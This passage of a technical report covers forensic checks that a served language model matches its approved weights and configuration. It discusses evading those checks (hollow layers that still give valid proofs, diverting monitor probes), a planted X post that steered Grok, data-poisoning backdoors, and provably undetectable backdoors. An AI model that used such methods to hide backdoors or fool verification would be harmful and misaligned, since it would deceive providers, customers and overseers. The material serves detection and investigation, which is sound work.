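They did not test maliciously altered weights. A copy with its refusals removed, like the one at Prime Intellect, might have shown only small gaps on ordinary prompts, but on a prompt that the original would have refused, the trusted model would probably have assigned a low probability to the first words of the answer. A provider that runs its own spot checks should therefore include the kinds of requests that an attacker would want to affect, as well as everyday ones.

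#### Fingerprints of the calculation

A second method, Activation-DiFR, needs far fewer tokens and no seed. While generating an answer, the provider's software compresses some of the model's internal values into a short fingerprint and stores it. The checker then computes a fingerprint for the same answer with the trusted weights and compares the two. This method detected four-bit quantisation almost perfectly from two tokens.

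However, fingerprints cannot show that the model generated the text. An intruder could write any answer, run it through the genuine model and store the resulting fingerprints, which would all pass. A provider trying to save money would gain nothing from this, because it would still have to run the full model, but an intruder who wants to change what customers read might accept the expense. When subversion is suspected, fingerprints should therefore be used alongside Token-DiFR, not in place of it.

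#### A check of five public services

Users of openly published models can already apply Token-DiFR at temperature 0, where it requires no seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five companies serving the same Llama model this way, on about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's answers were close to those of the original 16-bit model. Silicon Flow's resembled those of an 8-bit version, which is what the company advertised.

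The answers from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. The researchers therefore treat a high score as evidence of a different setup, not of a worse model. A dishonest provider could run the right model at temperature 0 and a cheaper one at other settings, so these spot checks work best for detecting accidental changes.

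### How many answers to check

Replaying every answer would be expensive, but a provider can replay a random sample. If a share *r* of answers deviates from what the approved model would have produced, and each check recognises a deviating answer, the chance that *n* checks find at least one is:

P(found) = 1 − (1 − r)^n

If one answer in 1,000 deviates, 1,000 checks have a 63% chance of finding at least one deviation, and 3,000 checks have a 95% chance. These odds don't depend on how many answers the service handles. For the service in the storage example, which handles 10 million requests a day, 3,000 checks would cover 0.03% of a day's traffic. At 5,000 tokens per request and an assumed $3 per million tokens, the checks would cost about $45.

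A sample of 3,000 would have a 5% chance of missing a subversion of that size, so *m* in the earlier formula would be 0.05.

These figures assume that every check recognises a deviating answer. A single answer of a few hundred tokens may be long enough to expose a completely different model, but it is too short to expose a slight change in the settings. If each check recognises only half of the deviating answers, the chance of catching at least one with 3,000 checks falls from 95% to 78%. Honest answers can also raise alarms. If 1% of them do, the sample will produce about 30 false alarms, compared with an expected three real deviations. The provider would need a stricter threshold for single answers, or a second test for those that raise an alarm.

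Random sampling also works poorly against a narrow attack. If an intruder alters ten of ten million daily answers, all for one customer, the altered fraction *r* is one in a million, and 3,000 checks have only a 0.3% chance of finding any of them. A customer that fears being singled out needs a separate sample of its own answers. After an alert, an investigator should first replay the answers from the suspect servers and hours.

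#### What the checker has to trust

In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) designed a full system around this kind of check to catch an intruder who controls a server and smuggles out the model's weights by hiding them in the wording of ordinary answers. Because the answers must match the seed, the intruder has very little freedom to change the wording. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model, which might otherwise take about a day, would take more than 200 days.

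Their design depends on several conditions that a provider must arrange beforehand:

- An append-only log records every input, output and seed.
- The intruder can neither predict nor influence which answers the checker will pick.
- A separate, uncompromised server runs the checks with trusted code and weights.
- No output leaves the data centre unless it belongs to a recorded input.

The seed should also come from the customer or from a gateway that the model server does not control. Otherwise an intruder could try thousands of seeds and log the one that gives a convenient answer, and the check would pass.

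Prime Intellect logs no requests, so it could not have replayed its customers' answers after the break-in. A provider with a zero-retention policy could still replay its own test requests, if they look like ordinary traffic. It could also replay a random sample of customer requests immediately after answering them and keep only the scores, if its contracts allow that.

### Proofs that nobody has to rerun

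A zero-knowledge proof would let a customer confirm that a provider had calculated an answer correctly, without rerunning the model or seeing its weights. The provider first publishes the model's architecture (the number, size and arrangement of its layers) and a commitment, which is a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. When it returns an answer, it can then supply a proof that some set of weights both matches the commitment and produces that answer from the given prompt.

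The time needed to produce a proof has been the main obstacle. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Each new token needs another pass, so proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days. A provider could send its answers at normal speed and prove only a few later for an audit, but even that would be practical only for short answers.

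*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports a scheme with much less overhead, which adds 0.97% to the time a LLaMA2 model takes to answer. The customer doesn't need an AI chip to check the result. The provider commits to the model's internal values, and the customer then asks for proofs about selected parts of them. The chance of missing a wrong answer depends on which parts the customer selects, so the guarantee is statistical and weaker than a proof of the whole calculation. The scheme also needs a trusted party to set it up.

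#### Valid proofs from a hollow model

*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that a provider can declare a large model, run a much smaller one and still produce complete, valid proofs.

The trick exploits how layers work in a transformer, the standard design for language models. Each layer adds its own result, f(X), to its input, X, so its output is X + f(X). If the provider chooses weights that make f(X) zero, the layer passes X on unchanged. A provider could declare 80 layers, fill 72 of them with such weights and run only the other eight. The proof would still be valid because the equations for all 80 layers would hold. Gong and colleagues also describe how to make layers look wider than they are, by arranging the weights so that only a small part of each layer carries information.

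They stress that the attack does not break the mathematics of the proofs. A proof shows that the answer follows from the committed weights, but not how much work those weights require or where they came from, so it would not expose an intruder who replaced the weights before the provider committed to them. If the intruder replaced them afterwards, they could not produce valid proofs unless the original weights gave the same answers.

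The remedy is to tie the commitment to a reference copy. The developer could compute the commitment from the released weights and sign it, as with a manifest. Customers could then reject proofs that use any other commitment. Gong and colleagues limit their attack to services without such a reference.

### Watching log-probabilities from outside

Customers of a closed model can't replay its answers, but they can record how the service behaves now and compare that with its later behavior. Some services make this easier by returning log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to its most likely tokens. These contain much more information than the chosen token alone.

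Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a very cheap monitor from them. It sends the single letter "x", asks for one token of output and records the log-probabilities of the leading candidates, between five and 20 of them depending on the provider. It repeats this several times in each of two periods. For each token *i*, it averages the log-probability over the first period to get a_i and over the second to get b_i. With *n* tokens, the test statistic is the average difference:

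S = (|a_1 − b_1| + … + |a_n − b_n|) / n

For example, if the average for one token moved from −0.70 to −0.74 and the average for another moved from −1.20 to −1.18, *S* would be (0.04 + 0.02)/2 = 0.03.

Rounding makes *S* greater than zero even when nothing has changed. To determine whether 0.03 is unusual, the monitor uses a permutation test. It pools the responses from both periods, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates *S*, then repeats this many times. If nothing has changed, the real split should give a value of *S* similar to those from the random splits. If only three of 1,000 random splits give 0.03 or more, the *p*-value is 0.003, and the model or something around it has probably changed.

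#### Small changes in the laboratory

To measure the monitor's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 slightly altered variants of each of five open models, 290 in total. They made some by fine-tuning on one to 512 examples and others by removing weights or adding random noise. They then compared log-probability tracking with model equality testing, which compares whole answers, and with a test that compares accuracy on 100 algebra questions.

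| Test | Score across all variants (0.5 is chance) | Cost of hourly monitoring for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. An unrelated one-letter prompt was enough because fine-tuning usually shifts nearly all the weights a little, which slightly changes the response to almost any prompt. Every method found it harder to detect the training of a small adapter. In one of the models, a single step of adapter training changed the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning. An attacker would normally train an adapter for much longer than one step, so real attacks could be easier to detect than these variants.

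#### Thirty-seven changes in live services

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider, every hour for more than four months in 2025. They compared each day's 24 responses with the previous 24. They had no way to confirm changes, so they set a strict threshold and reported a change only when *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

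They found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, 34 of them in openly published models. Over the whole study, this was a little less than one change per endpoint per year. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. In one case, the probabilities stayed the same but the tokens attached to them changed, probably because of a minor change to the tokenizer.

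Most alarms from such a monitor will therefore come from ordinary maintenance. Even so, the monitor can help date an intrusion. If a customer's record shows a jump on the afternoon of 8 November, the provider can look for a deployment at that time and has to explain the jump if it finds none. The customer needs to have started monitoring before the intrusion, or the altered model becomes the baseline.

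Few customers can rely on the method alone. Of 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, only 164, or 23%, returned log-probabilities. During the study, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for some models on OpenRouter, which blocked the study's one-token requests to them. An intruder who noticed hourly requests for "x" could send them to the original model. Sending only some traffic to the altered model would also weaken the signal. If one request in ten went there, the averages would move only a tenth as much.

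### Tests that need only the text

If a service returns only text, the checker has to compare answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin's model equality testing collects many answers to the same prompts from two sources, such as the same service this month and last month. It measures how often the answers have the same character or token at the same position. If answers from the same source resemble each other more than they resemble answers from the other source, the two sources probably differ.

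The rank-based uniformity test instead needs the weights of the model that the service claims to run. For each prompt, the checker gets one answer from the service and generates about 100 with the trusted copy. It scores every answer by how highly the trusted model ranked its tokens, then records the position of the service's answer among the others. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to take any position, so an uneven spread of positions over many prompts suggests a different model. Karvonen and colleagues note that this test does not reliably distinguish eight-bit versions from the original.

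#### Allowing for honest differences

Both tests can wrongly flag an honest provider, because two companies may serve identical weights with different temperatures, repetition penalties or default instructions. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) designed a test that allows for such differences. It was meant to catch a provider that secretly answers some requests with a cheaper model, but an intruder who diverts some of the traffic would leave a similar pattern.

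Their test also uses a trusted copy of the claimed model. For each token of an answer, it calculates the surprisal *s*, which is higher the less probable the model found that token. It also calculates the surprisal *H* that the model would have expected on average at that point, and the variance *v*. The score for the whole answer is:

z = Σ(s − H) / √Σv

Suppose an answer has a total surprisal of 60, the expected total under the model is 40, and the square root of the total variance is 5. Then *z* is (60 − 40)/5 = 4, so the answer's surprisal is four standard deviations higher than expected for text generated by the model.

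A provider's usual settings tend to make all its answers slightly more or less surprising, while a substitute model produces particular answers that stand out. The test therefore finds the temperature at which the batch's scores balance around zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set the threshold, the researchers generated honest answers under 16 to 19 plausible configurations and chose a count that honest batches from any of them would rarely exceed. For 200 answers, the thresholds ranged from five to eight.

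Mei and colleagues tested 26 ordinary endpoints that served a Qwen or a Gemma model. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. They then mixed in answers from other models. When a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on one AI chip. After they adjusted model equality testing and the rank-based test for the same honest variation, neither could detect the main substitutes at that rate.

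The test did much worse when the substitute was the previous release of the same Qwen model. It detected one provider's version 33% of the time with short answers and 69% with long ones. With long answers from the developer's own platform, it almost never detected the older release, even when that release answered a quarter of the requests. An altered copy of the current weights, which the researchers did not test, could be even closer to the original on everyday prompts.

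Deciding which configurations count as honest also takes judgement. When Mei and colleagues left settings that discourage repetition off the list, the test wrongly flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits. With the full list, it flagged a provider that openly adds its own system prompt in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. A customer might want to know about such a prompt, but adding one does not change the underlying model.

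| Method | What the checker needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Trusted weights, logged prompts and seeds | Misses small changes if the hardware differs |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities and an earlier baseline | Most services do not return them |
| Model equality testing | Many answers from each source | Misses small or partial changes |
| Rank-based test | Trusted weights and about 100 local answers per prompt | Misses eight-bit versions |
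| API-TAIL | Trusted weights and a list of honest configurations | Misses close relatives of the model |

An outsider investigating a closed model can use only log-probability tracking and model equality testing, because the other methods require access to the model's weights. A regulator could ask the developer to run those other methods, but would then have to trust the developer to report the results accurately.

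### From a difference to its cause

An alarm from any of these tests means the answers no longer fit the reference. The cause could be a new chip, a routine update, an edited prompt or an intruder, and the score alone cannot distinguish between them. Chauvin and colleagues accept this limit and propose their monitor as a cheap first step that leads to a closer investigation.

A checker with the weights can narrow down the possible explanations by replaying the same answers under different assumptions. If the answers fit an eight-bit version much better than the 16-bit original, quantisation is a likely explanation, as it was for Silicon Flow. If they fit last month's release, an old version may be back in service. The investigator can then look for a matching entry in the deployment log and approval records.

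A test that raises no alarm does not rule out subversion. A backdoor that responds only to a rare phrase will almost never show up in answers to an outsider's own prompts. Replaying a sample of real traffic is more likely to reveal it, because the sample might include a request containing the phrase. But if the attacker uses the phrase in only five requests out of 10 million, a sample of 3,000 has about a 0.15% chance of including one. Even a sample that includes the phrase would not reveal a backdoor in the developer's original weights, because the trusted copy has it too.

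Replaying also doesn't check whether the recorded input was tampered with. If someone has altered the system prompt or planted a false document in the retrieval store, the trusted model will receive the same altered text and give the same bad answer, so the comparison will show no difference.

The log could also be false. An intruder who controls the server could send a customer one answer and log a different one from the genuine model. Every replay would then match the log. To detect this, investigators have to compare the log with a second record, such as the customer's own transcript.

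## Behaviour that depends on more than the stored model

In two cases from 2025, a service's behaviour changed without any reported change to the model's weights. At xAI, someone edited a chatbot's instructions without permission. At Anthropic, engineers accidentally introduced three faults into the serving stack. In both cases, users saw only strange output and could not tell from it whether the instructions or the serving stack was at fault.

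### Grok's instructions

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and one version replies to posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began to mention claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces a post in which xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning. The new text was an instruction to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever added it had bypassed the company's review process. xAI did not name the person or publish the text.

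xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could review every change. It also promised new checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and a 24-hour team to deal with bad answers that automated systems missed.

Grok's statement to users that "some rogue employee" was responsible is not evidence, since a chatbot can produce a plausible explanation with no record of the edit in its input. But xAI's promise about employees implies that it suspected an insider. It had also blamed an employee in February, when Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025). An xAI co-founder wrote that the employee had expected that change to help and had not asked anyone to confirm it, according to independent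 researcher Simon Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (2025).

People noticed the May edit within hours because it affected Grok's replies on unrelated subjects such as business software. If it had affected only answers about South African politics, it might have lasted much longer.

#### What the published prompts left out

In July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI blamed a bad update rather than a person. It said the update, made on the evening of 7 July, changed code that ran before the model, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The update brought back outdated instructions and was active for 16 hours. In a statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model".

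xAI's staff experimented with the instructions and identified three lines that had caused the behaviour. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison found that this line had never appeared in the prompts that xAI had been publishing since May. Two days earlier, he had guessed that different lines were to blame. An outsider with an incomplete reference copy can therefore easily blame the wrong text. Willison recommended that xAI publish each prompt automatically when it deploys it, because the company was still doing this by hand.

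The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reports that by November 2025 xAI was regularly releasing the prompts for several versions of Grok. These are the prompts the company says it uses, and even a complete collection would not show which one produced a particular answer.

The weights affect how a model responds to a changed prompt. Willison quotes the developer Ian Bicking, who doubted that a prompt edit could fully explain the July episode because he thought other companies' models would not have gone so far after a similar edit. An investigator who finds that a prompt change triggered the behaviour may not have found its only cause.

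### Three faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) explains why some users of its Claude models had been getting worse answers since August.

| Fault | Began | What it affected | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing software sent ordinary requests to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | From 4 September, in stages |
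| A wrong setting on one type of AI chip made unlikely tokens probable | 25 August | Some answers from three models, with stray Thai or Chinese characters or broken code | 2 September |
| A compiler bug sometimes discarded the most probable token | 25–26 August | Claude Haiku 3.5, and possibly two other models | 4–12 September |

A fault in a small share of requests can affect many people. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. If the misrouting rate had stayed at 0.8% and the software had routed each message independently, a user who sent 45 messages would have had a 30% chance of at least one going to the wrong type. But the software tended to send follow-up messages to the same server as the first, so some users were affected much more than others. The fault was far rarer for people who used Claude through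 Amazon or Google, so a test through either company would probably have missed it.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late that month. It gives several reasons:

- The first complaints looked like normal variation in feedback.
- Its tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake.
- Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.
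- The three faults overlapped and had different symptoms on different platforms.
- Complaints jumped on 29 August, when a routine change sent more requests to the wrong servers, but staff did not immediately connect the two.

The compiler bug surfaced when engineers removed an old workaround, thinking they had fixed the underlying problem, and exposed a deeper one. It was especially hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, so it can't be sure whether users of that model were affected, but it reversed the change there as a precaution.

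Checking the servers against signed reference copies would have been little help, because Anthropic had deployed the faulty code and settings itself. Routing records could have helped more, and they need not contain any customer's text, so engineers could use them without reading private conversations. If one group of servers had handled 16% of all requests but 60% of the requests that led to complaints, engineers would have had good reason to check those servers first. Anthropic later calculated the share of misrouted requests, so it evidently had some such records, but it had no clear way to connect complaints with its recent changes.

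### Parts that are supposed to change

Other parts of a service change all the time, but system prompts and serving code usually change only when staff release a new version, so a provider can compare them with an approved copy.

| Part | Legitimate changes | What an investigator needs later |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval store | Staff add, correct and delete documents | Every write, who made it and where the text came from |
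| Agent memory | The agent saves notes from its conversations and work | The message or tool result behind each note |
| Tool definitions | Developers revise tools and the descriptions that the model reads | The description in use and the version of the program behind it |
| Routing | Software moves requests between servers as demand changes | The server and model version that handled each request |

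Suppose a provider hashes its retrieval store on Monday night, and the store receives 200 edits on Tuesday, each to a different entry. Tuesday's digest will differ from Monday's whether staff made all 200 edits or an intruder made one of them. Hashing each entry separately would identify the 200 that changed, but not which one the intruder changed. Monday's digest can confirm that Monday's backup is intact, but not whether text written since then is genuine.

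Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend freezing a copy of the store after an incident. Regular snapshots improve on this but miss entries that are added and deleted between them. If an intruder adds an entry at 10:00 and deletes it at 16:00, no nightly snapshot will contain it, even though the model may have used it in thousands of answers.

### Keeping a history of every write

A provider can fill those gaps by recording each change as it happens:

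1. Take a full snapshot of the store, S_0, and sign its digest.
2. Send every later write through a program that records it first. Each record contains the time, the entry's identifier, the old and new text, the account responsible, the origin of the text and any approval. The program signs the record and adds it to a tamper-evident log.
3. To recover the store as it was at time *t*, load S_0 and apply every recorded write up to *t*, in order.
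4. For each answer, record the identifier and digest of every entry that went into the context.
5. If an entry later looks suspicious, search those records for the answers that used it.
6. If the agent saved notes after reading the entry, treat them as suspect too, and search for the answers that used them.

The origin of a text is often more informative than the account that added it. When a program imports a web page, the account belongs to the program, while the origin is the page's address and the download time. Without a record of the origin, thousands of entries would appear to come from the same trusted writer.

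The history also makes hashing useful again. The provider can use it to rebuild the store's current state and compare the digest with the live store's. If they differ, either someone bypassed the recording program to change the live store or the history is incomplete. This check would catch an intruder who edited the database directly with administrator rights, but not one who used a stolen account to make a normal, recorded edit. To catch the second, the provider has to check the recorded writes against its approvals.

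Investigators should rely on the recorded list of entries for each answer rather than repeat the search. Retrieval software usually finds documents through embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. If the provider has since recalculated the embeddings, the same question may bring up different documents even though nobody has edited them.

Storing the history costs little. At 10,000 writes a day and 5,000 bytes each, 180 days of history takes up 9 gigabytes. Listing ten entries for each of 10 million daily requests, at 40 bytes per entry, takes up 720 gigabytes over the same period, which costs about $14 a month at the price assumed earlier. Deletion is harder because the history may contain personal data that the provider has to erase. The provider can delete the text and keep the digest, but it can then no longer fully rebuild the store for that period.

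A write history also doesn't cover text that the model reads from outside the provider's systems. In July 2025, according to Willison, xAI explained that Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme. Nobody had written anything to xAI's own stores. For live searches, the provider needs to save what the model received, because the page may change before anyone investigates.

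### The financial assistant again

Dehghantanha and Homayoun's invented case of an assistant that promotes a fraudulent product is a good test of what a write history adds. The assistant has a system prompt, a retrieval store, records of past customer interactions and a tool that makes transactions after a set of policy checks. The investigators begin with five plausible causes: poisoned fine-tuning examples, a corrupted entry in the retrieval store, hidden instructions in other text, a model update, or weak controls on the transaction tool.

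#### The firm

Some invented figures can show how a write history would support the firm's finding that the suspicious entry in its store was not enough to cause the behaviour. Suppose someone added the entry on 12 March, and the assistant had already recommended the product 300 times by then. After that date, the logs show:

| Investment answers after 12 March | Total | Recommended the product | Share |
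|---|---|---|---|
| Entry in the context | 6,000 | 540 | 9% |
| Entry not in the context | 4,000 | 360 | 9% |

The entry cannot explain the first 300 recommendations, and it made no visible difference afterwards. The firm should still compare similar questions, because the software retrieves an entry only for certain subjects. The firm could also rerun some requests with the entry removed, but if the provider has updated the model since March, those tests will run on a different model.

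The firm has evidence that the policy checks ran as configured, but it also needs a history of the settings to determine whether someone had changed them. If nobody had, the rules were probably too weak to stop the transaction. Without access to the weights, the firm can have only medium confidence about the cause, even if it can largely rule out its own store.

#### The provider and the regulator

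The model's provider traces the behaviour to poisoned examples through training-data attribution, methods that estimate which training examples influenced an output. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn elsewhere that such methods are often approximate and do not automatically prove a cause. The provider also lacks the firm's store. If the poisoned examples had taught the model to react to a phrase in the suspicious entry, neither company could have discovered this alone. The equal shares in the invented figures make that explanation unlikely.

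The regulator builds a surrogate model that imitates the observed behaviour. The surrogate shows that the harmful pattern was systematic, but not what caused it. A write history would help if the firm had regularly sent the regulator the latest root of the log. The regulator could then check that nobody had rewritten the history after the incident, and repeat the firm's comparison. The regulator would still depend on the provider for evidence about the weights.

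The firm finally files a report that combines its own evidence with the provider's and grades each claim separately. It assigns high confidence to the claim that the fine-tuning was poisoned and medium confidence to its account of how the assistant's deployment contributed. It assigns low confidence to the behaviour seen from outside, because the model has since changed. That grade seems too low, because authentic transcripts are good evidence that the assistant gave those answers, even if nobody can reproduce them. The regulator's explanation of the answers does deserve low confidence.

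### What investigators recovered from a real agent

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can send emails, run commands and control a web browser. They installed it on a virtual machine, carried out a series of actions and copied the disk after each one. They then compared each copy with the one before it to see which files the action had changed.

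The session transcripts held the richest evidence. They contain messages, tool calls, results and whatever reasoning the model's supplier returns. OpenClaw keeps its memory in text files, and Gruber and Hilgert could partly rebuild earlier versions of them from the edits recorded in the transcripts. But a user or an intruder can edit the same files in a text editor without leaving an entry in the transcript. A history of writes by every program, not just the agent, would capture those edits too.

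OpenClaw also doesn't save the full context it sends to the model, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun place near the top of their order of volatility. It deletes separate runtime logs after 24 hours, in a clean-up that usually runs when the program starts. A tool call that appears in those logs but not in the transcript may mean that someone has tampered with the transcript.

The transcripts can also mislead. When the main agent gives a task to a temporary helper agent, the helper's transcript labels the instruction as coming from a "user". An investigator who took this literally could blame a person for something the main agent decided to do.

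#### The same request, different traces

Gruber and Hilgert found that repeating an action under the same conditions did not always leave the same traces. When they asked for a reminder, OpenClaw might create a scheduled job or edit a file of tasks that it checks periodically. They attribute the variation to the model picking tokens partly at random, slight differences in context as memory and files change, and different responses from outside services. Configuration files, stored credentials and folder layouts were the same every time, while the model's reasoning, choice of tools and memory notes varied.

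This weakens conclusions from missing evidence. If the scheduled job isn't there, the user may still have asked for a reminder that the agent stored elsewhere, so an investigator has to know every place where the agent could have put it. It also weakens conclusions from a single rerun, so investigators should repeat a test many times with and without the suspect entry. If the agent misbehaves in 20 of 50 runs with the entry and in one of 50 without it, the entry almost certainly contributes. If the agent never misbehaves in 50 runs with the entry, the entry could still have an effect, because behaviour that occurs in 6% of runs has about a 5% chance of not appearing in 50.

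The study covers one agent on one operating system and leaves out working memory and network traffic. A hosted service might keep better records, but its model's behaviour would still vary from run to run.

### Is this just database forensics?

Database investigators already use transaction logs to find out who changed a record, and they can restore a database to an earlier moment. These methods carry over well to the history of a retrieval store or an agent's memory. Staeves and colleagues support the comparison by arguing that AI systems leave traces in the same places as other programs. With good logs, investigators can establish who wrote an entry, when it changed and which answers it was retrieved for.

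They are much less useful for working out what the entry did. In a payroll database, a false salary leads to a wrong payment, and anyone can read the code that connects the two. A sentence in the employee's name field telling the software to double the salary would have no effect. Databases have a related weakness, in which attackers type commands into a form and poorly written software runs them, but programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data separately. Language models have no equally reliable way to separate the two. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they studied put trusted and untrusted text into the same context. The agents' written safety rules are only guidance to the model, and later text can override them.

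An entry can therefore be valid by every database standard and still subvert the system. In February 2025, Fabian Stelzer posted a message on X containing a made-up word and an instruction. When a user's prompt included the word, Grok found the post and replied with a haiku praising an AI product, according to Willison. Stelzer had written an ordinary post from his ordinary account, so an investigator looking for a forged record or a stolen password would have found neither.

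Such instructions can also target particular users. Willison describes earlier research on Grok, whose system prompt at the time included the user's name, X handle and location. An attacker could plant text that affected only one person or one country. An investigator who repeated the question from another account would get a normal answer, so the replay has to include the original user's details.

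Instructions can also work in combination. If a suspicious answer had ten documents in its context, removing one at a time and running each test 50 times takes 500 runs. If two of the documents each contain an instruction that can cause the behaviour on its own, removing either one changes nothing, and the investigator has to try removing all 45 pairs, which takes another 2,250 runs. Testing every possible combination would take more than 50,000. The investigator may find a starting point in the model's reasoning, but Gruber and Hilgert warn that many suppliers return only a summary of it, and that the reasoning often omits what influenced the answer.

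Removing a planted instruction is also harder, because an agent that has read it may save it as a note in its own words, and a search for the original sentence won't find that note. OpenClaw also summarises long conversations to save space, and a summary can carry the instruction forward in another form. Deleting the original entry leaves these copies in place. The provider has to use the recorded origins to find and remove every note derived from it, and may have to discard any notes with no recorded origin.

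## What matching or changed weights do not reveal

A weights file that matches its reference copy may still contain a backdoor that someone planted before the developer signed the reference copy. If the file differs, the investigator has a long list of changed weights but still has to find out how the model now behaves.

### Poison that arrives before the signature

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. In data poisoning, an attacker writes documents that pair a trigger phrase with some bad behaviour and waits for a developer to collect them. The developer then unknowingly signs a model with a backdoor.

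Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many documents such an attack needs. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in each model's training data. To teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger, each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens.

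The attack failed with 100 documents and worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the attack's success depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the data. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share, which would make large models harder to poison.

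The same pattern appeared when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000. *SilentCall* (2026) reports that the number of poisoned examples also determines whether a backdoor takes hold in agents that secretly call tools.

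The study does not show that finished AI assistants contain such backdoors. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the researchers did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

Finding the poisoned documents by reading the training data is impractical. The largest model in the study trained on 260 billion tokens, or 260 million documents at an assumed 1,000 tokens each. Someone who read a million of them at random would have about a 62% chance of seeing at least one of the 250 poisoned documents. But if an incident later reveals the trigger, a developer that kept its training data can search the data for it.

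### What the undetectability theorems prove

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models can contain backdoors that even a clever test cannot find. They studied classifiers, which sort inputs into groups. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans, and the company secretly wants to sell applicants small changes to their forms that guarantee approval.

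#### A backdoor that testing cannot find

The first construction works for any classifier and uses a digital signature. The company builds the public key and a signature checker into the model, and keeps the private key. The model checks whether some minor digits in each application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, form a valid signature on the rest of the application. An ordinary applicant's digits will practically never do so, and the model then answers as the original would. The company can sign any application and write the signature into those digits, and the model then gives the answer the company wants.

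The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but impractical to reverse. If they do, nobody without the key can feasibly find a single input on which the original and backdoored models differ, even by reading the backdoored model's weights. But someone who reads the weights might notice the part that checks signatures, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide.

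#### A backdoor that the weights do not show

The second construction withstands an inspection of the weights, but it covers only certain simple networks. The main example has one hidden layer and computes:

h(x) = sign[w_1·cos(2π(g_1·x + b_1)) + … + w_m·cos(2π(g_m·x + b_m))]

In honest training, the program draws each g_i at random and then learns the weights w_i from data. The attacker draws each g_i from a slightly different distribution, built around a secret vector *s*, so that g_i·s is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *s* to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the sign of every term and therefore the decision.

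Telling the two distributions apart is at least as hard as some well-studied problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use the same problems to design encryption that should resist quantum computers. If the problems are as hard as they seem, no efficient method can distinguish the backdoored network from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and training data. A similar result for another type of one-layer network assumes that a certain kind of pattern hidden in noise is hard to find.

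Neither theorem shows that a backdoor can be hidden this well in a large language model. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the second kind of backdoor would survive the further training that most networks receive after random initialization. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that later theorems cover more types of network, including some image-recognition models. All of these theorems assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly, which an intruder with write access to a provider's storage could do.

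#### What an earlier clean copy adds

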